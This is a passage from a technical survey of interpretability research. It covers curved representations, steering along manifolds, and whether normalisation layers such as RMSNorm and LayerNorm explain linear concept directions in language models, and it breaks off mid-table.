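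The maps worked best when restricted to about 150 to 250 dimensions, in models whose activations have roughly 3,000 to 5,000. The subspaces differed between subject areas, although the hierarchies had similar shapes inside them. A subspace of this size is small compared with the whole activation, but not with the number of parents. The data on places contain 263 parents at the level of countries, 22 at the level above and 5 at the top. The size of the subspace is therefore weak evidence about whether the model represents this hierarchy compactly. The maps also work on continents they were not trained on, which is better evidence for linearity.

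### Steering along curves

If a concept's values lie on a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve. On the weekday circle, the midpoint between Monday and Thursday lies 22 per cent of the way from the centre to the circle and represents no day. Normalisation does not move the midpoint back to the circle, because it rescales the whole activation, of which the weekday plane is only a small part.

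Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested such paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They averaged the activations for each answer at layer 28, fitted a smooth curve through the averages, and moved the activation from one answer to another either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the days in order. Along the straight line, probability jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day.

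They also measured how far the model's outputs strayed from those it produces without steering:

| Task | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

A reverse test searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths bent much like the fitted curve, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other tasks.

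This is good evidence that the curvature affects behaviour, with two reservations. First, both paths start and end at the same points, so the experiment compares only the values in between, and a straight path works just as well for changing Tuesday to Friday. Second, layer 28 comes after the layers in which Feucht and colleagues saw the circle of answers form, so the experiment is evidence more about the format of the answer than about how the model worked it out.

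Intermediate values matter more for a continuous quantity. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a model whose predictions follow a bell curve. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 moved the mean through 500, but by then the predictions were much more spread out. Steering along the curve formed by the activations moved the mean and kept the spread about the same.

For traits such as power-seeking, nobody knows in advance what the curve should look like. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from data. The method maps each activation to a new space whose coordinates include products of the original ones, takes a straight step there, and maps the result back, which gives a curved path. In multiple-choice tests on Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the probability of power-seeking answers by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering.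 On Phi 3.5 mini, it raised the probability of answers that accept correction by 93 points, compared with 2. For tone of voice, curved steering scored higher than straight steering on rudeness in Phi (100 against 61 on a 100-point scale) but lower in Llama (26 against 86), and it did worse on humour in both models.

Raval and colleagues conclude that activation spaces are curved, but their evidence for this is weaker than their steering results. Their method moves different activations in different directions, which would also help if a trait consisted of several concepts, each with its own straight direction. They found that separate clusters of activations needed different steering vectors, which fits this explanation.

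Their direct measure of curvature is also flawed, because it depends on the scale of the codes. They trained autoencoders to compress activations into short codes, then divided the distance between two activations along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their codes. They treat ratios well above 1 as a sign of curvature. But if encoding shrank all distances tenfold, the ratio would be 10 even for flat data.

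### Measuring how much is linear

The experiments so far examine one concept at a time. *How to Track Your Tangent Space* (Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to split a whole activation into a linear and a curved part without knowing which concepts it contains.

The activation manifold is the set of activations that actually occur at a layer. The tangent space at an activation h consists of the directions in which one can move a little from h and stay on the manifold. If h contains a concept vector with some strength, making the concept slightly stronger gives another possible activation, so the concept vector lies in the tangent space. On a circle centred at the origin, however, one can only move at right angles to the point's own vector, so that vector has no component in the tangent space.

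For example, suppose the first two coordinates of h give a point on a circle of radius 1, and the third gives the strength of an ordinary concept. At h = (0.6, 0.8, 2), the tangent space is spanned by (−0.8, 0.6, 0), which points along the circle, and (0, 0, 1). Projecting h onto this space gives the linear part, (0, 0, 2), and leaves the curved part, (0.6, 0.8, 0).

In a real model, the tangent space has to be estimated. Mackey and colleagues do this mainly by finding the directions in which the embeddings of similar tokens differ, then computing how small changes in those directions would alter the activation at a later layer.

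Mackey and colleagues checked the method on a small network with 16-dimensional activations. The network had to add two numbers modulo 53 (keeping only the remainder after division by 53) and reproduce a list of eight numbers, most of them zero. It used two circles for the addition and straight directions for the list. When they kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the rest of each activation, it still added perfectly but could no longer reproduce the list. This was an easy case, because the circles were nearly perfect and the network had enough dimensions to keep the two tasks apart. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the network, and 22 of its 28 features covered the two circles piece by piece.

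They then applied the split to Qwen 2.5 7B, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. They measured interpretable content with the J-lens, a refinement of the logit lens that first applies a linear approximation of the later layers. Each test prompt has a word that the model should represent internally but has not written, such as a rhyme, the corrected form of a typo or an intermediate result in a sum. The table shows how often this word was among the J-lens's top ten, and its median rank on the arithmetic prompts, where lower is better.

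| Model | Top ten: whole, tangent, remainder | Arithmetic rank: whole, tangent, remainder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41%, 55%, 1% | 35, 6, 12,942 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 51%, 42%, 35% | 7, 26, 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60%, 57%, 21% | 7, 17, 16 |

In Qwen and Llama, the tangent part of the activation contains nearly all the information the J-lens can read, and in Qwen removing the remainder helps. The result for OLMo is less clear, which Mackey and colleagues attribute to a poor estimate of its tangent space. On arithmetic, where the number helix suggests curvature, the remainder alone did better than the whole activation in OLMo, and Llama seemed to need both parts. Qwen still did best with the tangent part, so this comparison does not always reveal curvature on a task whose representations are known to be curved.

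The tangent part may include more than single directions, because the test checks whether a component can grow or shrink, which is Olah's second requirement, and does not count dimensions. If the weekday circle can vary in intensity, each day's vector lies in the tangent space and the test counts it as linear. Engels and colleagues found that the circles in GPT-2 did vary in radius and looked more like cones. The J-lens could also miss content that later layers extract non-linearly, because it is a linear readout.

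The split between the tangent part and the remainder also depends on how one measures angles and where one puts the origin. Mackey and colleagues use Euclidean geometry around the zero vector because the residual stream is a sum and RMSNorm divides by Euclidean length. When they whitened the activations of Llama 3.2 3B instead, the tangent part did worse and the remainder did much better.

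## The case that normalisation explains linear representations

The usual argument that normalisation explains linear representations starts from scale invariance. A component that reads the residual stream through a normalisation layer is unaffected by the length of the stream vector. Lengthening a vector preserves its direction but can move it out of a bounded region, so a model whose components all read this way should do better with concepts represented as directions than as bounded regions. Other support comes from the geometry of spheres and from proofs about small or idealised networks.

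### Directions and polytopes

The scale argument came up on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, in a debate about *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). Many networks consist of ReLU neurons, which output w·h + b when this is positive and zero otherwise. Each neuron has a flat boundary where w·h + b = 0, and together these boundaries divide activation space into flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within each polytope, the network is a linear map plus a constant. Black and colleagues proposed polytopes, instead of directions, as the basic units for understanding a network.

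One of Black and colleagues' objections to the view of features as directions was that rescaling an activation can change the effect of its direction. When they scaled up the activations at one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, it classified a cougar as a cheetah. The same can happen with just two neurons, such as a pair that compute max(0, h₁ − 3) and max(0, h₂). The activation (2, 1) gives (0, 1), while (6, 3), which points the same way, gives (3, 3), 45 degrees away from (0, 1). So a direction has a reliable meaning only within some range of lengths, which Black and colleagues said the view does not specify.

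InceptionV1 has no LayerNorm or RMSNorm, but a commenter on the forum pointed out that transformers normalise the residual stream every time a component reads from it. In the example, RMSNorm turns both (2, 1) and (6, 3) into (1.26, 0.63), so the neurons return (0, 0.63) for both. This rescaling is harmless if concepts are directions, but if they are polytopes, it could move an activation into the wrong one. That would be hard to prevent because the divisor depends on everything in the stream. The commenter therefore suggested that normalisation should create strong pressure towards representing concepts as directions.

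Lee Sharkey, who co-wrote the paper, replied that this seemed reasonable, but that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful. If every boundary passes through the origin, for instance, each polytope is an unbounded cone, so lengthening an activation never takes it out of its cone. Each layer is also non-linear, so explanations may need polytopes anyway. Sharkey had not thought much about LayerNorm in this context, and wanted to know whether the pressure was real and, if so, strong enough for researchers to ignore polytopes.

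The commenter disagreed about the second qualification. The directions view requires only that the activations between the non-linear steps have meaningful directions, so the layers themselves can be non-linear. A non-linear step can turn one set of meaningful directions into another, and only a non-linear step can produce new ones, because a linear map just recombines the directions it receives.

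### What scale invariance guarantees

A later post on the forum LessWrong worked out the argument for the MLP layers of GPT-2-style models. It calls a direction monosemantic if an MLP applies the same linear map plus constant to every activation along that direction. Because LayerNorm is scale invariant, every direction is monosemantic in this sense at every MLP. The polytopes still exist and divide the sphere into patches, each corresponding to a cone of directions in the stream. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, which blurs the edges of the patches, but length still has no effect.

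The result is weaker than the word "monosemantic" suggests, since it does not establish whether a direction has one meaning that a person would recognise. It also covers only activations made up of that direction alone, as a reader of the post noted. Adding other concepts can push the activation into a different patch. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream gives the strength of some concept, and a neuron fires when that coordinate exceeds 1 after RMSNorm. The activation (2, 0, 0) becomes (1.73, 0, 0) whatever its original length, so the neuron fires. If a second concept changes the activation to (2, 3, 0), the normalised first coordinate falls to 0.96 and the neuron no longer fires, although the first concept is as strong as before.

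Normalisation makes the effect of each concept depend on the others, which fits poorly with the sparse-sum version of the hypothesis, where each concept contributes separately. The reader suggested that the influences of many other concepts might largely cancel out. As a test, the post's author proposed rotating an activation gradually from one direction to another and measuring how smoothly the MLP's output changes.

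Another forum comment goes further, calling LayerNorm the main reason to think of features as directions, because no active part of the network has access to the residual stream's length. The reply attributes this partly to the training objective. Output probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, and a model can increase the correct logit by aligning the activation with the correct row of the unembedding. The person replying had also trained small transformers without LayerNorm, which behaved roughly the same way.

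The first commenter answered that length matters for logits too, since a dot product depends on it, and that without LayerNorm the intermediate components could use length as well. This persuaded the other person that LayerNorm was the larger influence, though nobody had produced new evidence at that point. The small transformers are weak evidence against that conclusion, because they came from experiments with a different purpose.

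The scale argument also has a logical gap. Scale invariance rules out bounded regions in the stream, but it allows any set of activations made up of whole rays from the origin, including many non-linear arrangements. For example, if the condition h₁h₂ > 0 holds for h, it also holds for ch for any c > 0, but no linear probe can detect it. The colour of an Othello disc has this form. Deriving linear readability from normalisation therefore requires a further argument.

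### Clusters on a sphere

The geometry of spheres supplies one. Let x and c be vectors of length 1. The squared distance between them is

||x − c||² = ||x||² + ||c||² − 2x·c = 2 − 2x·c,

so the points near c are exactly those whose dot product with c is large. More precisely, x lies within an angle θ of c if and only if x·c ≥ cos θ. The points that satisfy this form a cap, like the region around a pole on a globe, and the condition is a linear probe with weights c and threshold cos θ. If all examples of a concept fall inside one cap and everything else falls outside, the concept is linearly readable.

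In flat space ||x||² varies from point to point, so this simplification fails. For example, a cluster at (0, 0) with other activations at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) is compact, but no straight line separates it from the rest. On a sphere, other points cannot enclose a cluster in this way. *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere* (Wang and Isola, 2020) gives this as one advantage of normalised representations.

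The clusters can also be quite loose. In 4,096 dimensions, a cap that extends 80 degrees from its centre has a cosine threshold of 0.17, about eleven times the typical cosine between unrelated directions, so few unrelated activations would fall inside. The learned gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, but linearly separable clusters stay separable because the gain is an invertible linear map.

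But the clusters come from training, not from the sphere. Wang and Isola studied contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same image and dissimilar vectors to different images. They proved that, as the number of comparison images grows, the loss rewards two properties: alignment, meaning that paired images get nearby vectors, and uniformity, meaning that the vectors spread evenly over the sphere. They then compared three encoders with the same architecture that mapped small photographs to points on a circle. One had random weights, one was trained to classify the images, and one was trained contrastively. The contrastive encoder's vectors were the most evenly spread, with paired images close together. All three encoders had outputs on the circle, so the difference must come from training.

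Some concepts don't form one compact cluster. If a concept's examples form two clusters at opposite poles of the sphere, with everything else around the equator, no single threshold separates them from the rest.

The argument also applies only after normalisation, while many researchers train probes on the unnormalised residual stream. There, the condition for the cap becomes h·c ≥ ||h|| cos θ, which is linear in h only if the cap is a hemisphere. Take the cap of directions within 60 degrees of (1, 0). The activation (10, 0) is inside it, while (10, 30) and (10, −30) are about 72 degrees from the centre, so they are outside. In the raw stream, no line can separate (10, 0) from the other two because it lies halfway between them, but after normalisation a line can.

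### Keys that attention cannot select

Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, found a practical consequence of the same geometry. Attention takes the dot product of the current token's query vector with the key vector of each token it can draw on, and gives the most weight to the token with the largest result. Suppose three keys are (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0). A query favours the third key if its first coordinate is positive and the first key if it is negative, so no query favours the second.

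A key inside the convex hull of the other keys (the smallest convex region containing them) can never receive the highest score. If LayerNorm gives all keys the same length, they lie on a sphere, and no point on a sphere is inside the hull of other points on it. A query pointing in the same direction as a key then gives that key the highest score.

Brody and colleagues trained a four-layer GPT-2-style model on Wikipedia, with and without the scaling part of LayerNorm. Without scaling, 51 per cent of the keys in the first layer and 32 to 37 per cent in the other layers were impossible to select, compared with none in the model with scaling. The model without scaling also had higher training and test losses.

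Their model had only 8 dimensions, though, and they report that the effects are less evident in larger models. They expect that in a high-dimensional space a key will rarely fall inside the hull of the others, whether or not the model normalises. This also weakens the argument from caps. In the plane, four points are enough to enclose a cluster, but in thousands of dimensions other activations would have to surround it on every side. Normalisation prevents such enclosure, which might be rare anyway.

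### Turning length into direction

Information about length can survive normalisation if the activation also contains a component of fixed size, though the argument so far has assumed that length is lost. In the debate about polytopes, Noa Nabeshima suggested that some GPT-2 models may use a direction with a very large value in this way. Suppose an activation is (a, 100), where a is the strength of a concept. Rescaling it to length 1 gives about (0.01, 1) for a = 1 and (0.02, 1) for a = 2, so doubling a still roughly doubles the first coordinate. If the second coordinate were 0, both activations would become (1, 0).

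Nabeshima compared this to a flaw in StyleGAN, an image generator whose pictures contained blobs like water droplets. Its developers suspected that the network created a strong local spike to carry signal strength past a normalisation step, and the blobs disappeared when they removed that step. The suggestion about GPT-2 is only a guess based on this comparison.

Normalisation can also do useful computation, because dividing a vector by its length is a non-linear operation. *Re-Examining LayerNorm* describes a toy network, built only from linear and normalisation steps, that learned to make two classes almost linearly separable.

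### A linear truth direction in a small transformer

The strongest result for this position uses the same division. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proves that normalisation can make truth linearly readable in a one-layer transformer, and that truth is not linearly readable in the same model without normalisation.

Their training data consist of four-token sequences, each with a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France Paris Italy Rome". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. An error in the first pair therefore means that the second attribute is also random, so a model that detects the error can make better predictions. Natural text may contain a weak version of this pattern. Ravfogel and colleagues found that, in a collection of annotated news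 articles, two events from the same article were both marked as certainly false in 0.09 per cent of cases, about twice the rate expected if errors were independent.

In the model, each token z has an input vector e_z and an output vector u_z, and each position t has a vector p_t. All these vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to one another. The model has no MLP. At each position, it averages the vectors of all tokens so far, multiplies the average by a learned matrix W, and adds the result to the current token's vector. It then divides the sum by its length and applies the unembedding.

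After training, W has roughly the following effect, where α and β are positive numbers:

W e_France = −α e_France + β u_Paris

W e_Paris = α e_France − β u_Paris

The first line retrieves the capital and subtracts the country, and the second retrieves the country and subtracts the capital. For "France Paris" the two sum to zero. For "France Rome" they sum to −α e_France + β u_Paris + α e_Italy − β u_Rome, and nothing cancels. True pairs therefore produce shorter activations than false ones.

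Normalisation also helps to explain why the model learns to subtract the country. Once W has learned to add u_Paris to e_France, the two vectors share the fixed length of the normalised activation. Only the part along u_Paris raises the logit for "Paris", so removing e_France makes that logit larger. Without normalisation, e_France would have no effect on the logits, and training would not teach the model to remove it. In Ravfogel and colleagues' mathematical analysis of training, most of W's structure beyond retrieving the capital depends on normalisation in this way.

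At the second token, the average is over two tokens, so the model adds half of the sum above. If we leave out the position terms in W, which cancel in the simplest case, the activations before normalisation are

true: e_Paris + p₂

false: e_Rome + p₂ + ½(−α e_France + β u_Paris + α e_Italy − β u_Rome).

Both have a component of exactly 1 along p₂, the vector for the second position. After normalisation, this component is 1 divided by the activation's length, so it is larger for true pairs. For α = β = 1, the numbers are:

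| | True pair | False pair |
|---|---|---|
| Length before normalisation | 1.41 | 1.73 |
| Component along p₂ before normalisation | 1 | 1 |
| Component along p₂ after normalisation | 0.71 | 0.58 |

A probe that reads the component along p₂, with a threshold of 0.64, separates true from false even though p₂ has nothing to do with truth. It works because p₂ is a fixed component, like the large one in Nabeshima's suggestion, and normalisation turns the difference in length into a difference along p₂.

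The margin is the distance from either kind of pair to the threshold. Ravfogel and colleagues state that it is at least

1/(2√2) × (1 − 1/√(1 + α² + β²)),

which is about 0.149 for α = β = 1. However, their calculation of the lengths drops the factor of ½ that comes from averaging over two tokens. With that factor restored, α² + β² in the formula becomes (α² + β²)/4 and the margin is about 0.065, half the gap between 0.71 and 0.58. Truth is linearly readable either way.

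Without normalisation, no linear probe can separate the true pairs "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" from the two false pairs made by swapping the capitals. Each unnormalised activation is the sum of one part that depends on the country and another that depends on the capital, so the two true activations add up to the same vector as the two false ones. A linear probe's outputs must then have the same total for the true pairs as for the false pairs, so it cannot place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. The four activations are arranged like the corners of a square, with the true pairs on one diagonal and the false pairs on the other, just as black and white discs are in Othello.

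The model can use the difference in length when it predicts the final token. After a true first pair, the activation is shorter, so normalisation enlarges the logits and the model becomes more confident in the answer it has memorised. After a false pair, the model gives equal probability to the correct answers for the first and second subjects.

### From the small model to real ones

The proof shows that the small model needs some non-linear step to make truth linearly readable and that normalisation is enough, but not that the step has to be normalisation. Normalisation is the only non-linear step between this model's embedding and readout, because the model has fixed attention weights and no MLP. In a full transformer, an MLP could in principle make truth linearly readable instead.

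Ravfogel and colleagues also trained an attention-only model that learned its embeddings and attention weights, using 512 subjects and 99 per cent true sequences. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches, but truth became linearly readable only after about 7,500. As the theory predicts, linear classifiers succeeded after the normalisation step, but before it they did no better than always guessing the more common answer. The effect still appeared when 99.9 per cent of the sequences were true. When all of them were true, it appeared in the simplified model but not in the fully trained one, possibly because a model that learns its attention weights learns to ignore the first pair when that pair is never wrong.

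Small transformers with MLPs, trained on simple English statements, went through the same two phases. By the end, the last layer separated true from false almost perfectly. These runs do not isolate the role of normalisation, because the models contained other non-linear steps.

Larger language models show some of the predicted behaviour. In Llama 3 8B, the correct final word of a factual sentence was about 4.6 times less likely after two false statements than after two true ones. Steering with the difference of means between true and false statements tended to raise the word's probability again. These results are evidence that the model tracks the truth of its context, but they would fit equally well if a component other than normalisation had produced the direction.

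In the more direct test, Ravfogel and colleagues examined training checkpoints of Pythia 6.9B, using prompts in which the earlier statements were either all true or all false. A linear probe's ability to distinguish the two cases, measured by AUROC, rose from 0.59 after 3,000 training steps to 0.83 after 143,000. They found no evidence that normalisation itself made truth linearly readable. The signal grew gradually over many layers, and they present their mechanism as one possibility among several.

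### Hidden variables on a sphere

Some more general proofs also connect hyperspheres with linear representations. They give conditions under which a trained network must linearly represent the hidden variables that produce the data, such as the position and lighting of an object in a photograph.

In 2021 Roland Zimmermann and colleagues proved such a result for contrastive learning. They assume that the vector of hidden variables, z, is spread uniformly over a hypersphere and that different values of z produce different data. They also assume that if one member of a pair has hidden vector z, the other has hidden vector z′ with probability proportional to exp(κ z·z′), which is like a bell curve on the sphere centred on z. The encoder f must output vectors on a hypersphere of the same dimension, and training must find the minimum of the loss with unlimited comparison examples.

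The contrastive loss also scores pairs by the exponential of a scaled dot product, f(x)·f(x′) divided by a constant called the temperature. If the temperature is 1/κ, the best encoder satisfies f(x)·f(x′) = z·z′ for all x and x′. The map from z to f(x) therefore takes the sphere to itself and preserves every angle, so it is a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This map is linear, so each hidden variable has its own direction in the output.

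Normalisation stops an encoder from sharpening the loss's probabilities without limit by lengthening all its vectors, as Wang and Isola explain. But linear recovery does not require a sphere. Zimmermann and colleagues also prove a version of the result for hidden variables in a convex region of flat space, with a loss based on distances instead of dot products.

Patrik Reizinger and colleagues extended this line of work in 2025 to ordinary classification, which is closer to what a language model does when it predicts one token from a vocabulary. They assume that each class has a centre v on a hypersphere and that the hidden vectors of its examples are distributed around the centre in proportion to exp(κ v·z). For two equally common classes a and b, the log odds given z are then κ(v_a − v_b)·z. A classifier that ends in a linear map computes these log odds as (w_a − w_b)·f(x), where w_a and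 w_b are its weights for the two classes. If training makes the classifier's probabilities correct, the two expressions must be equal, apart from a possible constant:

(w_a − w_b)·f(x) = κ(v_a − v_b)·z.

Each pair of classes gives one such equation. Given enough classes with sufficiently varied centres, the equations determine z as a linear function of f(x), so a linear probe can recover every hidden variable.

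This derivation assumes that the hidden variables lie on a sphere, but it does not depend on the length of f(x), so the network does not have to normalise its activations. The sphere is not necessary either, because the log odds would also be linear in z if the hidden vectors of each class followed a Gaussian distribution in flat space, with the same covariance for every class.

In a language model, the result would apply to the final activation, which is the input to the unembedding, and would not establish how the model represents concepts in its middle layers. The assumptions are also hard to check for text. These proofs assume hidden variables that vary continuously over a sphere, but many of the concepts that researchers probe for, such as whether a passage is in French or Spanish, take only a few values.

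## The case that normalisation only restates the hypothesis

The objection to most of these arguments is that they use "direction" in two senses. An activation's direction, h/||h||, is where the whole vector points, and it differs from token to token. A concept direction is one fixed vector that represents the same concept in every activation. Normalisation ensures that components read only the activation's direction, whereas the linear representation hypothesis is that models have concept directions. Someone who argues that concepts must be directions because normalisation preserves only direction switches from the first sense to the second, and so restates the hypothesis without explaining it.

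Everything a component can read from a normalised activation, including anything the model represents non-linearly, depends on the activation's direction. That would be true even if the model had no concept directions.

Braun's thesis cites normalisation both for and against the hypothesis, which shows that normalisation alone does little to settle the question. In support, it lists the idea that models represent features as directions to make them robust to normalisation, but it also says that normalisation and superposition encourage features to share directions or to spread over curved surfaces.

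### A concept in opposite quadrants

The condition h₁h₂ > 0, the earlier example of a scale-invariant concept that linear probes cannot detect, shows how large the gap between the two senses can be. The concept holds in the first and third quadrants, so if normalised activations are spread evenly around a circle, no linear probe can be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

A probe that always outputs "no" is correct on half the circle, or 180 degrees. Any other linear probe outputs "yes" on a single arc, cut off by a straight line. Each degree of that arc adds a degree of correct outputs where the concept holds and removes one where it does not. The concept holds in alternate quadrants, so the net gain is at most 90 degrees. A probe reaches this maximum by outputting "yes" on exactly one of the two quadrants where the concept holds, which makes it correct on 270 of the 360 degrees. Without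 a bias, the line must pass through the centre, so gains and losses cancel and the probe is correct on only half the circle.

Disc colours have this structure in the Othello model, a GPT-style transformer whose normalisation layers did not make the colours linearly readable. A later MLP could compute the product of the two coordinates and write the result along a separate direction, but then the MLP rather than normalisation would have made the concept linear.

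*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes a similar point about the transformer's architecture as a whole. If we add a vector v to the residual stream at some layer, every later component receives a different input and produces a different output, so the resulting change in later layers is neither v nor any simple function of v. The note attributes this mainly to the non-linear steps in MLPs and to normalisation, so it counts normalisation as an obstacle to linearity. It does not dispute that steering often works, but it treats this as an experimental finding that does not follow from the architecture.

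### Shares of a direction

A 2026 LessWrong post relies on the activation's direction to explain the whole model. It correctly observes that any information a vector still conveys after normalisation must lie in its direction. It then divides the direction into one share per coordinate, v_d/||v||. The vector (2, 4, 5) has length √45, about 6.71, so its shares are (0.298, 0.596, 0.745), and the post concludes that the third neuron contributes most.

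According to the post, this works for any network with normalisation, however complicated the earlier computation. One can follow the model's reasoning by tracking how the shares change from layer to layer and which token's unembedding row the activation approaches. On this view, a language model is a black box only because people have looked at lengths instead of directions.

The arithmetic is correct, and multiplying each coordinate of the final normalised activation by the matching entry of a token's unembedding row does give terms that sum exactly to that token's logit. But the shares are the original coordinates divided by 6.71. They have the same ratios, 2:4:5, so they contain no information that wasn't already in the activation, and an untrained network's activations have shares too.

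The shares also depend on the choice of axes. If we rotate the second and third axes so that the new second axis points along (0, 4, 5), the same vector has coordinates (2, 6.40, 0) and shares (0.298, 0.955, 0). The third share, previously the largest, is now zero. Another rotation would make all three shares equal, at 0.577.

A model with RMSNorm works equally well with either set of axes. *QuaRot* (2024), a method for running language models with 4-bit numbers, depends on this. It rotates the activations between components and adjusts the weights to match, which leaves the model's output unchanged.

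*KroQuant* (2026) checked this numerically with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. Rotating vectors, applying RMSNorm and rotating back gave the same result as RMSNorm alone, to within about two parts in a million. LayerNorm failed the same test because it subtracts the mean. However, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a LayerNorm model can be rewritten as an equivalent RMSNorm model, so the freedom to rotate exists in LayerNorm models too.

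The shares identify concepts only if the concepts line up with the axes, and normalisation gives no reason to expect that. The axes are not arbitrary inside an MLP, where the non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the model. However, the normalisation layers in a standard transformer act on the residual stream, not on those neurons.

### What normalisation does to a sum

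Normalisation also disturbs the sparse sum, because the reading of each concept comes to depend on the others. Let a and b be concept vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let the reading of a be the activation's dot product with a. If we normalise to length 1, the readings are:

| Activation | Length | Reading of a before normalisation | Reading of a after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
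| a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a + b | 1.41 | 1 | 0.71 |
| a + 3b | 3.16 | 1 | 0.32 |

The strength of a is the same in every row, but its reading falls as b gets stronger.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, examine what this means for attention. Suppose that a model has seen the name "Harry Potter" and has to continue a second "Harry". A known mechanism for this uses an attention head that looks up the previous token, for which only the token's position matters. If the activation is a sum of parts for position, word and other information, the most that the head can extract is

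x_position / ||x_position + x_word + x_other||.

The numerator contains only the position, but the denominator depends on everything else. Menary and colleagues prove that heads in a pre-norm model can read parts such as the position independently only if the parts are orthogonal and each has a constant length, which means each lies on its own sphere. Without normalisation, the parts would only have to be linearly independent.

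A part with constant length cannot vary in strength. In one dimension it can only be +c or −c, and in two dimensions its values lie on a circle. If normalisation pushes models towards this arrangement, it favours something more like the weekday circle than a concept whose strength varies along one direction.

Models seem to use the interference. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied "entropy neurons" in the last layers of GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and several other models. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero, and entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. They lengthen the activation without directly changing the logits much. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, so all the logits shrink and the model becomes less confident, usually without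 changing its top choice.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues fixed a neuron at its average value, once letting LayerNorm's divisor respond and once holding it constant. Holding the divisor constant made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it made a large difference for the six entropy neurons, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that fixing three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3 per cent, but had no effect in a version of the model without LayerNorm.

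The interference can also be extreme. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce enormous values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP writes these values into the residual stream and one near the end cancels them. In between, normalisation turns the activations at these tokens into nearly the same vector, whatever else they contain. In the table's terms, if b were 1,000 times as strong as a, the reading of a would be 0.001, though a probe on the unnormalised stream could still read a accurately.

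Those who think normalisation explains linearity can reply that the interference is usually small. If an activation contains 100 orthogonal concepts of equal strength and one more becomes active, the readings of the original 100 fall by only 0.5 per cent. Menary and colleagues measured the lengths of activations in a small pre-norm transformer trained on addition, giving more weight to tokens that received more attention and leaving out the start token. About 90 per cent of the lengths were within 20 per cent of the median.

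This reply preserves the sum but undermines the scale argument. That argument was that bounded regions are risky because normalisation shrinks a vector by an amount unpredictable to a component. If the divisor hardly varies, regions are nearly as safe as directions. Normalisation then multiplies every activation by about the same number, which cannot make a non-linear representation linear.

Normalisation might itself cause the near-constant lengths. When Menary and colleagues moved normalisation from the input of attention to the queries, keys and values, the lengths varied more, although the difference was small in one variant of the model. This is some evidence that normalisation affects the lengths of a model's activations, but it does not show whether concepts have fixed directions.

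### Cones and spheres

The sum and the sphere also describe different shapes. If strengths can take any positive value, multiplying a possible activation by a positive number gives another possible activation. Mackey and colleagues point out that the activations then form a set of cones that meet at the origin. For example, if there are three orthogonal concepts and at most two are active at once, the activations form three quarter-planes joined along the axes, like three sides of a box that meet at a corner.

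Normalisation turns each quarter-plane into an arc, and the three arcs form a triangle on the sphere. The activations (1, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0) map to the same point, so normalisation keeps only the ratio between the two strengths. If just one concept is active, normalisation removes its strength, because (1, 0, 0) and (5, 0, 0) both become (1, 0, 0).

Strength is an important part of the hypothesis. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) interprets strength as degree for properties such as loudness or redness, and for other concepts as roughly how much evidence the text gives for them. Olah writes in Anthropic's 2024 update that if length represents intensity, any change of meaning has to be a change of angle. All vectors on a sphere around the origin have the same length, so they can differ in angle but not in intensity.

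In a pre-norm model, the activations in the residual stream can form a cone while their normalised copies lie on a sphere. The hypothesis can be true of the stream even though every component reads the normalised copies. But the sphere is not evidence of a cone, because any arrangement of activations covering the same directions would produce the same sphere when normalised.

Supporters of the normalisation account can cite *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026), which found that linear probes were about as accurate on unit-length activations as on raw ones, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. Length may still matter for other purposes. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that, in models with LayerNorm, length seems to carry information about how deeply a word is nested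 in the sentence structure.

### Bending straight lines

RMSNorm preserves the direction of every vector, but it can bend a straight line of activations into an arc. The forum post on the geometry of LayerNorm, whose toy network was described earlier, shows that this bending can change what is linearly readable.

Suppose that activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and that the first coordinate is temperature, from −1 for very cold to 1 for very hot. If an earlier step adds 2 to that coordinate, normalisation has the following effect:

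| Temperature | Activation | After adding 2 | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hot | (1, 0) | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
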